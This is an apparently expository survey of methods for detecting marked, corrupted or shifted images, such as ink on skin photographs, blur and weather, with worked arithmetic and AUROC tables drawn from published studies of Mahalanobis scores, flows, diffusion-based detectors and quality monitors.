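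## Scribbles, ink marks and other overlays

A pen line across a photograph of a dog leaves most of the picture unchanged, unlike noise or blur. The unchanged part often still supports the right label, so a detector has to pick out a small abnormal region in an otherwise normal image.

### How pooling dilutes a small mark

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 first records each feature as a map, a grid of numbers that gives the strength of some pattern at each position in the picture. Many detectors need a single number per feature, so engineers average each map. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, use this average for the Mahalanobis score. For a grid of $J$ by $J$ positions, it is

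$$z = \frac{1}{J^2}\sum_{i=1}^{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} h_{ij}$$

If a mark changes the map by $\delta$ at $n$ positions, the average changes by $\delta n / J^2$. ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has early maps of 56 by 56, or 3,136 positions. A mark that covers 1% of the picture affects about 31 of them. If it raises the map by 5 at each, the average rises by about 0.05. A corruption that raised the map by 0.05 everywhere would change $z$ by the same amount.

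Whether a shift of 0.05 is enough to detect depends on how much $z$ varies among clean pictures. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the mark shifts $z$ by 2.5 standard deviations, which is easy to notice, but if it is 0.5, the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation and can't be distinguished from ordinary differences between photographs.

### Ink and colour charts on skin photographs

Anthony and colleagues tested how the colour of a mark affects detection. They ran 40 detectors in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks, with three types of network and 25 training runs. Seventeen of the detectors are feature-based and use hidden layers, as the Mahalanobis score does. Thirteen are confidence-based and use the output or the layer just before it. Of the remaining ten, five require training the classifier differently and five run a separate model.

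| Pictures | Classifier's task | Mark | Marked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Malignant or benign | Ink | 2,358 |
| Skin lesions | Malignant or benign | Colour charts | 8,964 |
| Chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or no finding | Squares covering 1% of the image | 1,282 |
| Metal nuts | Four conditions | Ink | 16 |
| Pills | Five conditions | Ink | 18 |

The training pictures contained none of these marks. The skin and factory pictures differ in whether ink counts as a changed appearance or a new class, but in both cases the detectors should accept the clean pictures and flag the marked ones.

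Marks that resembled the lesion in colour were generally easier to detect than marks that didn't. Anthony and colleagues call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people who were counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit. They compare each mark with the region of interest, the part of the picture where the evidence for the label should be. For skin lesions, its average colour is (176, 116, 77) in red, green and blue. Red charts average (222, 52, 57), so their distance from the lesion colour is

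$$\sqrt{46^2 + 64^2 + 20^2} \approx 81$$

The distance is about 124 for black charts. A cut-off of 90 puts red, orange and yellow charts in the "similar" group and blue, green, black and grey ones in the "dissimilar" group. Red is the only ink in the similar group, with green, purple and black inks in the dissimilar group.

The paper's headline result is that the Mahalanobis score has a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. This is probably a relative difference. Red ink has an AUROC of 77.0%, so a relative gain of 31.5% would put black ink at about 58.5%, roughly 18 points lower. A difference of 31.5 percentage points would put black ink at 45.5%, which is worse than guessing and seems unlikely given that green, purple and black ink together reach 63.6%. Anthony and colleagues also write "pp" elsewhere when they mean percentage points. They show the result for black ink alone only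 in a graph, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The table compares the Mahalanobis score with the maximum softmax probability on all three networks. All figures are AUROC in per cent.

| Network and score | Red ink | Other ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 63.6 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| ResNet18, softmax | 69.8 | 68.7 | 57.5 | 55.4 |
| VGG16, Mahalanobis | 80.0 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
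| VGG16, softmax | 60.1 | 59.8 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 79.5 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| ViT, softmax | 69.2 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 58.6 |

When the colour is unlike the lesion's, the Mahalanobis score loses between 10 and 28 points for ink and at most 1.3 for charts. The softmax score hardly changes with colour. Across all detectors on ResNet18, feature-based methods lose an average of 7.1 points over ink and charts, and confidence-based methods lose 1.5.

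A detector can have a smaller loss without being better. The softmax score is close to chance on charts of any colour, while the Mahalanobis score on ResNet18 detects nearly all of them. But on green, purple and black ink, the softmax score beats the Mahalanobis score by five points on ResNet18. The kind of mark affects these results more than its colour does.

### How firm the colour effect is

The red-ink results all come from the same 22 photographs. Repeating the training 25 times shows that the gap doesn't depend on one network's random initialization, but not that other red marks would give the same result. A significance test between red and green ink gave $p \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$, but it compared training runs, and green ink also appears in only 22 photographs. The chart test has far more pictures and a much smaller gap.

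Every figure in the table also comes from the setting that worked best for that kind of mark. Anthony and colleagues found that at some layers of ResNet18, the Mahalanobis score detects red ink no better than purple or black. A clinic has to choose the layer before it sees the marks, so detection in use would probably be worse than in the table.

Anthony and colleagues limited the chart results to charts that cover less than 10% of the picture, because detectors found larger ones almost perfectly in every colour. This left 2,133 of the 5,967 photographs with single-colour charts. The colour effect was therefore found only for small marks, and the pooling arithmetic gives a simple reason why a large mark would be easy to find whatever its colour.

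These small marks affect the diagnosis. In a conference presentation by Anthony and colleagues, ResNet18 is 90.8% accurate on ordinary skin photographs and 74.3% accurate on out-of-distribution ones. The paper reports a drop of about 20 points for purple ink and 9 for black. Even with a threshold that rejects a fifth of clean photographs, both detection scores miss more than half of those with purple, black or green ink. The Mahalanobis score accepts 64% of these photographs and 54% of those with red ink, while the nearest-neighbour score accepts 57% and 24%.

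### Recoloured charts and darkened hearts

Photographs with red charts might differ from those with black charts in more than chart colour. They could come from different clinics with different cameras, for instance. To isolate the effect of colour, Anthony and colleagues made counterfactuals, copies of the same photographs in which they changed each chart's average colour but kept its texture. Red, orange and yellow charts became black, and the others took on the average colour of a lesion.

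| Score (ResNet18) | Similar charts | Same charts in black | Dissimilar charts | Same charts in lesion colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.7 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 96.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.3 | 85.9 | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| Feature norm | 62.4 | 46.5 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| Softmax | 57.5 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 61.7 |

The feature norm in the third row scores a picture by the length of its feature vector. All four detectors did worse when the charts were recoloured black. Three did better when the charts were given the lesion colour, but the nearest-neighbour score fell by 1.6 points when it should have risen. Colour clearly matters by itself, though recolouring may also have had side effects.

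In the X-ray experiment, Anthony and colleagues changed the classifier instead of the marks. With classifiers trained on ordinary chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright, the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares more easily than dark ones, and AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest squares to the darkest. They then scaled the brightness of the heart region by one-third in the training images and trained new classifiers. With these, dark squares were easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.28% from the darkest squares to the brightest.

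Darkening the hearts made dark squares easier to detect, which is the best evidence that the effect depends on what the classifier has to look at. If marks were simply hard to find when their brightness was common in the training set, the dark squares should have become harder to detect, because darkening the hearts made dark areas more common. The control covers only one detector and one kind of artificial mark.

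The factory pictures add little evidence. On the pills, the Mahalanobis AUROC is 71.9% for red ink and 68.7% for yellow, but only 12 pills have red ink and six have yellow. The metal nuts have eight pictures with black ink and eight with blue. The two inks are almost equally far from the colour of the metal, at 45.1 and 40.9, and the cut-off of 42 falls between them. One table in the supplement lists blue as the similar colour, while another gives the results as if black were. The nearest-neighbour score is 71.0% for one colour and 36.9% for the other, and whether this large gap is evidence for or against the effect depends on which table is right.

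### Why an odd colour can add little distance

Marks in strange colours are harder to detect, although one would expect them to lie further from the training pictures. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the Mahalanobis score, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot among clean pictures. A shift of $d$ in a direction with variance $v$ adds $d^2/v$ to the squared distance, so a large shift can count for less than a small one. For example, a shift of 3 at variance 9 adds 1, while a shift of 2 at variance 0.25 adds 16. Skin and lesions differ in colour from one picture to the next, so features that follow colour could easily have high variance. A black or green mark may then move the features a long way in a high-variance direction but add little to the score.

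To test this, they split the features of an early ResNet18 layer into principal components, which are perpendicular directions that each have their own variance across the training pictures. They then measured how well each component separates marks of similar colour from marks of dissimilar colour. Components with more variance tended to separate the colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47 (1 would mean the two rankings match exactly). This moderate correlation at a single layer supports the explanation but does not prove it.

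The variance argument also explains only why a black mark adds little distance. For a red mark to add more, it must disturb features that normally vary little, perhaps by activating features the network uses for lesions. The correlation does not test whether this happens.

The results from detectors that run a separate model are harder to explain. Deep SVDD learns to place ordinary images close to a central point, and Foreign Patch Interpolation learns to spot pieces pasted in from other images. Neither uses the classifier or is given the lesion's location, yet both had similar drops in performance on marks of dissimilar colour. Anthony and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is not just a by-product of a classifier that copes well with the marks. It also suggests that some of the effect comes from the images themselves rather than from what the classifier has learned to look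 at.

Only DDPM-MSE showed no appreciable loss on any of the three skin tests. It uses a diffusion model to rebuild each image and then measures the difference pixel by pixel. It is much slower than the Mahalanobis score, taking about 4.8 seconds per image compared with 12 milliseconds.

### Colour jitter and subspace projection

Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures so that the classifier relies less on exact colours. These are the ink results for ResNet18, with red ink first and other ink second:

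| Score | No jitter | Light jitter | Heavy jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 / 63.6 | 85.6 / 70.9 | 87.3 / 75.2 |
| Softmax | 69.8 / 68.7 | 63.5 / 71.8 | 58.4 / 71.7 |

Anthony and colleagues conclude that jitter is not a reliable fix, and it is a poor way to close the gap between red and other ink. With light jitter, the Mahalanobis score still shows a difference of nearly 15 points between the two groups. But light jitter raised the score's AUROC by at least seven points for both groups and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 points, so it is worth using if the aim is simply to catch more ink with this score. Heavy jitter lowers accuracy by 5.5 points, and with the softmax score even light jitter makes red ink harder to detect.

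Subspace projection works on the finished network. It takes the five principal components that best separate the mark colours, collects them in a matrix $U$, and removes them from the feature vector $F$:

$$F_{\perp} = (I - UU^{\top})F$$

Removing a direction can improve detection if clean pictures lose more distance than marked ones. No picture ends up further from the training set than before, because the removal takes a positive term out of the distance. Suppose a clean photograph of an unusually pale patient lies 6 from the average in a colour direction with variance 9, and 0.5 from it in a second direction with variance 0.25. Its squared distance is $4 + 1 = 5$. An inked photograph lies 3 from the average in the colour direction and 0.8 in the second, so its squared distance is $1 + 2.56 = 3.56$, and the clean photograph is wrongly ranked as more unusual. Without the colour direction,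 the squared distances are 1 for the clean photograph and 2.56 for the inked one, so the inked photograph is ranked as more unusual.

In the actual test, they chose the components with the colour charts and then applied the projection to the inked photographs:

| Score | Red ink, before → after | Other ink, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 77.0 → 77.5 | 63.6 → 75.8 |
| Feature norm | 75.1 → 75.3 | 52.9 → 74.5 |
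| Negative-aware norm | 75.6 → 75.3 | 48.5 → 76.8 |
| XOOD-M | 80.8 → 68.5 | 63.9 → 61.0 |

For the first three scores, the gap almost disappears and red ink is no harder to detect than before. XOOD-M, another feature-based detector, gets worse on both groups. On colour charts, its AUROC for similar colours falls from 88.5% to 61.2%.

Performance depends on how many components are removed. The Mahalanobis score reaches 67.0% on other ink with two removed and 75.8% with five. With ten removed, it drops to 59.4% on other ink and to 53.7% on red ink, the latter little better than guessing. Choosing the components also requires example pictures with marks in known colours. Charts worked well enough as examples for ink, but both come from the same collection of skin photographs, so this transfer is easier than one to unforeseen marks. The projection adds only about two milliseconds per image.

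### Marks that raise the classifier's confidence

In an earlier study, Anthony and Kamnitsas found low softmax results like those on charts. They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested detectors on 250 photographs with rulers and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. The softmax score had an AUROC between 49.3% and 55.8%, depending on the images and the network. The Mahalanobis score, applied to an early layer, had an AUROC between 72.5% and 77.1%.

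They also made a clean copy of each of the 478 marked images by hand, covering the mark with a patch from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. They avoided generative models, which could have added new artifacts or changed the correct diagnosis. Comparing the two images in each pair shows how the mark itself affects the classifier.

A mark can make the classifier more confident. For example, a two-class classifier with logits of 1.5 and 0.5 gives the leading class a probability of 0.73. If the lines of a ruler happen to resemble a pattern that the network associates with that class, they might raise its logit to 2.5 and its probability to 0.88. The picture then looks more in-distribution with the ruler than without it. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that such chance resemblances are one cause. Another is that networks built from ReLU units, a very common component, have a known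 mathematical property that lets them assign high confidence to inputs far from the training data.

Two photographs illustrate the rise in confidence. The diagnosis is right only with the ruler in one, and wrong only with the ruler in the other. Two examples cannot establish how often confidence rises. The AUROC figures are broader evidence for a weaker claim, that marks did not lower confidence enough across these images for the softmax score to be of much use.

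The pairs also showed that some correct diagnoses depended on the mark. When Anthony and Kamnitsas used the softmax score to discard uncertain cases, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate, but the share of marked images that the classifier got right only because of the mark increased. Accuracy figures count these cases as successes, although the diagnosis would change if somebody moved the ruler. Filtering with the Mahalanobis score removed more of the marked images but could leave less accurate diagnoses. Using both filters left the most trustworthy diagnoses but discarded more images.

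### Text and watermarks as cues

In these medical experiments, the marks were absent from training. Web photographs, however, often already carry text and watermarks, and a classifier trained on them can learn to use those marks as evidence. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes a unit in an ImageNet network that responds to text, either in the scene or laid over it. The 500 images that activated the unit most came from only a fraction of the classes, so a watermark was a useful hint about the label for that network.

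*Mark My Words* (2023) looked for the same habit in 20 well-known ImageNet networks. The researchers added watermarks to clean images and measured how well each class's logit alone separated the marked images from the unmarked ones. For most kinds of text, the most responsive classes were ones that often show text, such as "web site" and "book jacket", but for Chinese characters they had no natural connection with writing. The researchers attribute this to a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a network gets the right answer from an accidental cue. Some other classes responded to the *absence* of Chinese watermarks.

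*Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) overlays each training image with its class number in handwritten digits, so that every Pembroke corgi carries "263". The digits are meant to spoil the data for anyone who copies it for training, because a network can learn to classify by the number instead of the dog. If somebody then wrote "263" on a photograph of a cat, such a network could answer "corgi" with high confidence, and a softmax detector would accept the picture.

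Accidental cues have a weaker effect in the same direction. Regmi (2026) notes in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* that classifiers mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones more often when the training set contains accidental correlations. Medical collections have this problem too. *Skin Deep Unlearning* treats marks and instruments in skin photographs as sources of bias and tries to train melanoma classifiers to ignore them. Anthony and colleagues removed every inked photograph from their training set. A hospital that trains on its whole archive would probably leave some in, and the ink might then be both familiar to the classifier and a source of bias.

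### From skin and factory parts to ordinary photographs

The pooling arithmetic and the $d^2/v$ rule hold for any picture, as long as the detector averages its feature maps and uses the Mahalanobis score. The colour effect is less certain to carry over. A skin classifier is trained on one kind of object in a narrow range of colours, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes, from strawberries to buses, so there is no single colour that a scribble could share with the region of interest. If the effect exists on ImageNet at all, it may differ from class to class.

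Small marks may also be harder to detect in ordinary photographs than in skin photographs, which resemble one another in framing, lighting and background, so even a small addition can stand out. Ordinary photographs often contain wires, branches, lettering and logos that resemble pen strokes. These objects increase the normal variation in the features that a scribble disturbs, and a larger $v$ means a smaller distance. However, ImageNet has far more training pictures, from which a network might learn features that distinguish ink from wires.

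The choice of network adds more uncertainty. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, rank Mahalanobis methods among the most effective on ImageNet-scale tests but find that their performance varies greatly between models. They trace much of this variation to differences in the length of the feature vectors, and scaling every vector to length 1 reduces it. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, also find that results can change substantially with a network's pretraining data and fine-tuning. Anthony and colleagues left out large pretrained models such as CLIP because these may have been trained on the test photographs or similar marks. They also trained their main classifiers without colour changes, although many ordinary image classifiers are trained with them. Their own jitter experiment shows how much such training can alter the results.

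Researchers could easily test this directly by drawing the same random scribbles in red and in green on ImageNet photographs of strawberries and of Granny Smith apples. If the skin results carry over, detectors should find the red scribbles more easily on the strawberries and the green ones more easily on the apples.

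## Detectors built to notice changes in image quality

Training a classifier to name objects rewards it for ignoring blur, noise and rain, so its features and logits may contain little information about them. Several research groups have instead built detectors that learn what undamaged photographs look like, or what damage looks like, regardless of the picture's subject.

### Why a faded photograph can look too normal

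An obvious approach is to fit a generative model to clean photographs and flag any picture to which the model gives a low probability density. A normalizing flow is a network that computes this density exactly. Each of its steps can run backwards. Together they turn the picture $x$ into a list $z$ of the same length that follows a simple known distribution, and the network keeps account of how much it stretches or squeezes the space around $x$:

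$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* tested GLOW, a well-known normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10-C. Its log-density detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 100% at every severity. For Gaussian blur, AUROC fell from 44.3% at severity 1 to 5.2% at severity 5, and for reduced contrast it fell from 39.2% to 2.2%. The model assigned higher density to images as they became more blurred or faded.

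A toy example shows how a density-based detector can miss a corrupted image. Suppose each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32-by-32 picture independently follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0, which represents mid-grey. Apart from a constant, the log-density is then $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2$, which averages about −1,536 for ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of about 39. Halving the contrast halves every value and raises the log-density to about −384, which is 29 standard deviations above average. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers it to about −1,920, which is ten standard deviations below average. A detector that flags only low densities therefore catches the noisy picture but misses the faded one, because its density is higher than that of ordinary pictures.

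The pixels of real photographs are not independent, but flows mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and blur makes neighbours easier to predict.

Another score is the length of the log-density's gradient, which measures how steeply the log-density changes as the pixels change. With GLOW, this score fails in the opposite direction. It detects the strongest blur with an AUROC of 85.5% and the lowest contrast with 91.2%, but its AUROC for Gaussian noise is below 1% at every severity.

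### CovariateFlow

CovariateFlow, the paper's own method, changes both the density that the flow learns and the score computed from it. A filter first splits the picture into a smooth version, $x_L$, and the remaining fine detail, $x_H = x - x_L$. The flow then learns $p(x_H \mid x_L)$, the density of the detail given the smooth version. It only has to learn what detail normally goes with a given patch of light and colour, not which objects appear in photographs. Training uses clean, unlabelled pictures.

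For a new picture, the detector computes the log-density and the length of its gradient. It expresses each as a distance from the clean average, in standard deviations, and adds the two distances. The sum is the normalized score distance (NSD):

$$\mathrm{NSD}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{\lVert\nabla_x \log p(x)\rVert - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|$$

An image whose log-density is 3 standard deviations above average and whose gradient is 2 below has an NSD of 5, and so does an image whose log-density is 3 below and whose gradient is 2 above. A large NSD indicates an altered image, so the detection score is the negative of the NSD.

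The table gives CovariateFlow's AUROC in per cent on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Log-density | Gradient length | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 1.9 | 99.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2 | 77.4 | 73.8 |
| Contrast | 10.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| Snow | 74.4 | 36.3 | 57.7 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| JPEG compression | 48.0 | 58.0 | 47.4 |
| All 19 types | 58.3 | 45.5 | 74.9 |

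The combined score seldom beats the better of its two parts by much, and it is clearly worse for snow and brightness. It does avoid their near-total failures, but it still does no better than guessing on JPEG compression.

Most of the improvement comes from the two-sided score, NSD. Switching from log-density to NSD raises GLOW's average from 57.7% to 69.3%, and CovariateFlow's design changes, including splitting off the fine detail, add another 5.6 points. NSD requires a backward pass through the network for every image to compute the gradient.

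CovariateFlow's AUROC averages 72.3% on ImageNet200-C, which has 15 types of corruption in pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, but on noise it does not rise steadily with severity. It is 51.7% at severity 1, 42.2% at severity 2 and 89.9% at severity 3, while the log-density alone gives 29.3%, 68.9% and 94.0%. Pictures with the mildest noise tend to have a higher log-density than clean ones. As the noise grows, the log-density falls back through its usual value, where a two-sided score can barely distinguish noisy pictures from clean ones.

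The same oddity appears with slight brightening, where the log-density AUROC is 24.8% on ImageNet200-C but 57.0% on CIFAR-10-C. This is probably because the corrupted ImageNet files were saved with light JPEG compression, which removes fine detail. If so, the detector is partly responding to the compression.

### Counting first digits

A test based on Benford's law needs no network at all. The law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude:

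$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers in a dataset begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. The frequency coefficients of natural photographs, which measure how strongly brightness varies at coarse and fine scales, roughly follow this law. To check a picture, a program divides it into small blocks, converts each block into these coefficients, and counts their first digits. It then measures how far the counts depart from the law or from the counts for clean photographs.

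Noise disturbs this pattern by swamping the many small coefficients in smooth areas. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the coefficients' units, about 36% of the swamped coefficients begin with 1. If the standard deviation is 5, about 22% do. Lower contrast should be much harder to detect because it multiplies every coefficient by the same number, apart from rounding, and numbers that follow Benford's law still follow it when multiplied by a constant. The test takes little enough computation to run inside a camera, but it reduces a picture to nine counts, so it cannot show where the damage is.

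### Diffusion trajectories and the kind of shift

None of these scores identifies what is wrong with a picture, and Jaziri and colleagues prove that any single number has this limit under mild conditions. For example, suppose pictures A and B both score 1, and C and D both score 2. One source produces A 40% of the time, B 10%, and C and D 25% each. Another produces A 10% of the time and B 40%, with C and D unchanged. Both sources produce each score half the time, so no test that uses only the scores can tell them apart.

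Their method, DISC, replaces the single number with a long list. It uses a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from pictures. For each of several noise levels, DISC adds noise to the picture, has the model remove it and measures the difference between the noisy and cleaned versions in several ways. These include the squared error per pixel, the similarity of local structure, the distance between features in a pretrained network, and changes in texture and frequency. If $D_\sigma$ is the model's output at noise level $\sigma$ and $d^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th measure, each entry in the list is

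$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma,\, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big)$$

DISC detects shifts by passing the list to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits data at random and treats points as unusual if only a few splits separate them from the rest. It also passes the list to a small network, trained on labelled examples of each kind of shift, to identify which kind has occurred.

For CIFAR-10, the five kinds were adversarial changes, mirror images, butterflies, handwritten digits, and black patches covering up to 20% of the picture. For ImageNet, they were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Guessing among the five would be right about 20% of the time.

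| Input to the naming network | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single older score | 52.9% | 23.5% |
| All older scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, collecting ten ordinary detection scores works almost as well as using the diffusion model. The gain on ImageNet is large, but the task there is partly to recognise which dataset an image came from, because enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures and handwritten digits have their own textures. All of ImageNet-C counts as one kind, so the test doesn't show that DISC can tell fog from noise. The naming network can also only assign images to the five kinds in its training examples, so it would give a scribbled photograph one of those labels.

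As a plain detector, DISC is weak on corruptions, with an AUROC of 55.7% on ImageNet-C. The network-feature distance alone does better, at 60.6%. The energy score reaches only 51.6%, although it was above 80% in the ImageNet-C comparisons described earlier. This is probably in part because Jaziri and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, which averages away much of the noise and other fine damage.

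DISC does better on photographs with black patches, where it reaches an AUROC of 76.7%, and its texture measure alone reaches 89.8%. A patch of uniform colour has very little texture, so this result is weaker evidence about thin pen lines. DISC also has to run the diffusion model at each noise level, 10 for ImageNet and 20 for CIFAR-10, so it needs far more compute than a score from a single pass.

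### Degradation manifolds

An object detector is a network that draws boxes around the objects it finds in an image and labels them. Heavy fog can cause it to draw no boxes, which is the same output it should give for an empty road. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a separate monitor that assesses the image rather than the boxes.

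The monitor combines features from several layers of the object detector into a compact vector, the embedding, and scales it to unit length. It learns which positions in each feature map to weight more heavily instead of averaging them evenly, so in principle it could dilute a small damaged area less than ordinary pooling does. The experiments used corruptions that mostly affect the whole picture, not scribbles or stickers.

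Training uses a contrastive method. A program draws a random chain of alterations, such as blur followed by compression, and applies it to two different photographs. The two embeddings, $z_A$ and $z_B$, should end up close together, while those of pictures altered in other ways should move away. The standard loss for this purpose is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{z_A \cdot z_B/\tau}}{\sum_{j \neq A} e^{z_A \cdot z_j/\tau}}$$

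where $j$ runs over all the other embeddings in the training batch and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest ones. If $z_A$ has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 and 0.2 with two other pictures, the fraction is about 0.69 at $\tau = 0.5$. Training tries to push it towards 1. Two photographs of different scenes can satisfy the loss only through what they share, which is the damage.

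The program also makes hard training examples by shrinking altered images and enlarging them again. This keeps the scene and the original alteration but removes some sharpness, and the monitor has to learn to detect that loss.

The detector averages the embeddings of clean photographs to get $\mu$. It scores a new image by the similarity $z \cdot \mu$, where $z$ is the image's embedding, and flags the image if the score is low.

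Becker and colleagues tested the monitor on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with a mixture of corruptions. The next table gives the AUROC scores in per cent. All but the last two scores use features from the same object detector, YOLOv10-m.

| Score | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| Activation histograms | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
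| Gram matrices | 63.9 | 77.8 | 85.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 62.9 | 70.3 | 74.6 |
| ARNIQA (image-quality network) | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| Confidence in the boxes (RetinaNet) | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |

The advantage is greatest for mild damage, where box confidence is almost useless. YOLOv10-m's features evidently contain good evidence of damage that the generic scores do not capture. The comparison slightly favors the manifold, though, because it was fitted to damaged images, while the generic scores were fitted to ordinary ones.

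The monitor also works without retraining on scenes unlike those in COCO. Its AUROC ranges from 94.2% to 98.5% on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, and from 83.7% to 96.8% on drone pictures from VisDrone. A different camera may still require a new threshold. Becker and colleagues also stress that distance from the clean average does not predict whether the object detector will fail. The detector can still place every box correctly in a visibly damaged picture.

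### Corrupted pictures as stand-in outliers

A detector trained on corrupted images depends on which corruptions were chosen for training. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach further by training the classifier with an extra class, "none of these". The method creates examples of this class by combining patches from two training photographs of different classes and corrupting the result. A ten-class classifier thus gets an eleventh output, which flags unfamiliar images. The method needs no outside collection of unfamiliar images and adds almost no computation when the classifier is in use.

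These detectors were mainly meant to catch pictures of new classes, and the corrupted mixtures stood in for those pictures during training. A network can do well on such training by learning something much narrower, such as the seams between patches or the grain of one noise generator. The loss does not reward it for noticing other kinds of damage. In the Outlier Exposure work, for example, the classifier memorised its training noise.

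Becker and colleagues reduced the risk by using one family of programs for training and another for testing. But both families include noise, blur and compression, so the test measures transfer to new versions of familiar damage more than to unfamiliar kinds. In more demanding experiments, they trained the monitor with and without synthetic weather, then tested whether it could distinguish real photographs taken in clear conditions from those taken in bad weather. The figures are AUROC in per cent.

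| Photographs | Weather | Trained without synthetic weather | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD | Heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |

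Training on synthetic weather improves detection in every row, so some of what a monitor learns from it carries over to real weather. The choice of training alterations matters a lot. Without synthetic weather, the monitor missed much of the rain in BDD, even though it had trained on many combinations of other alterations. Snow in Seeing Through Fog remains hard to detect with or without it.

These figures probably overstate the monitor's performance somewhat. The team removed ambiguous pictures, such as those showing only a wet road. Photographs taken in different weather also often differ in place and traffic, which may have helped the monitor tell them apart. A stricter test would train the monitor without one type of damage, then measure how well it detects that type.

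### TASTE and harmless shifts

A monitor of image quality treats all damage alike, including damage that makes no difference to the classifier. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine a model of the training pictures with the sensitivity of the classifier. For each picture, their method computes

$$r(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

Here $f$ is a number the classifier computes, usually the probability of the predicted class. The gradient $\nabla f$ shows which changes to the pixels would affect that number most. A diffusion model estimates $\nabla \log p$, the direction of change that would make the picture more like the training pictures. The term $\Delta f$, the sum of the second derivatives, corrects for curvature. Under mild conditions, the average of $r$ over the training distribution is exactly zero. Because the diffusion model is only approximate, the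 method subtracts the average measured on clean pictures and flags any picture whose result is far from zero in either direction.

An example with two numbers instead of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the training points follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, so that $\nabla \log p(x) = -x$, and the task is to compute $f(x) = x_2 - x_1$. Then $\nabla f = (-1, 1)$, the curvature term is zero, and

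$$r(x) = x_1 - x_2$$

Moving 10 units from the centre along the diagonal leads to about (7.1, 7.1). This point is extremely unlikely, but $r$ is 0 and the correct answer is still 0. Moving 10 units at right angles to the diagonal leads to about (7.1, −7.1), which is just as unlikely, but now $r$ is 14.1 and the correct answer has changed a lot. Both points get the same density score. Kozyra and Reinert ran this experiment with a small trained network in place of the exact formula. Across all directions of shift, the average of $r$ was largest where the network's prediction error was largest.

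They found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Sliding a digit across a larger blank background changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the average of $r$, while rotating it lowered accuracy and raised $r$.

TASTE's results are less impressive on photographs. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10-C is 61.9%, compared with 62.6% for the energy score and 61.2% for the maximum softmax probability. AUROC may be the wrong measure here, since TASTE is designed to accept altered pictures that the classifier handles well, and accepting them lowers its AUROC. A fairer test would measure how well $r$ separates the alterations that cause errors from those that don't.

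The ImageNet tests cover adversarial attacks and unfamiliar datasets but not corruptions. Kozyra and Reinert had to drop the curvature term in these tests because estimating it took too much computation. Even without it, TASTE took about 122 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the softmax score.

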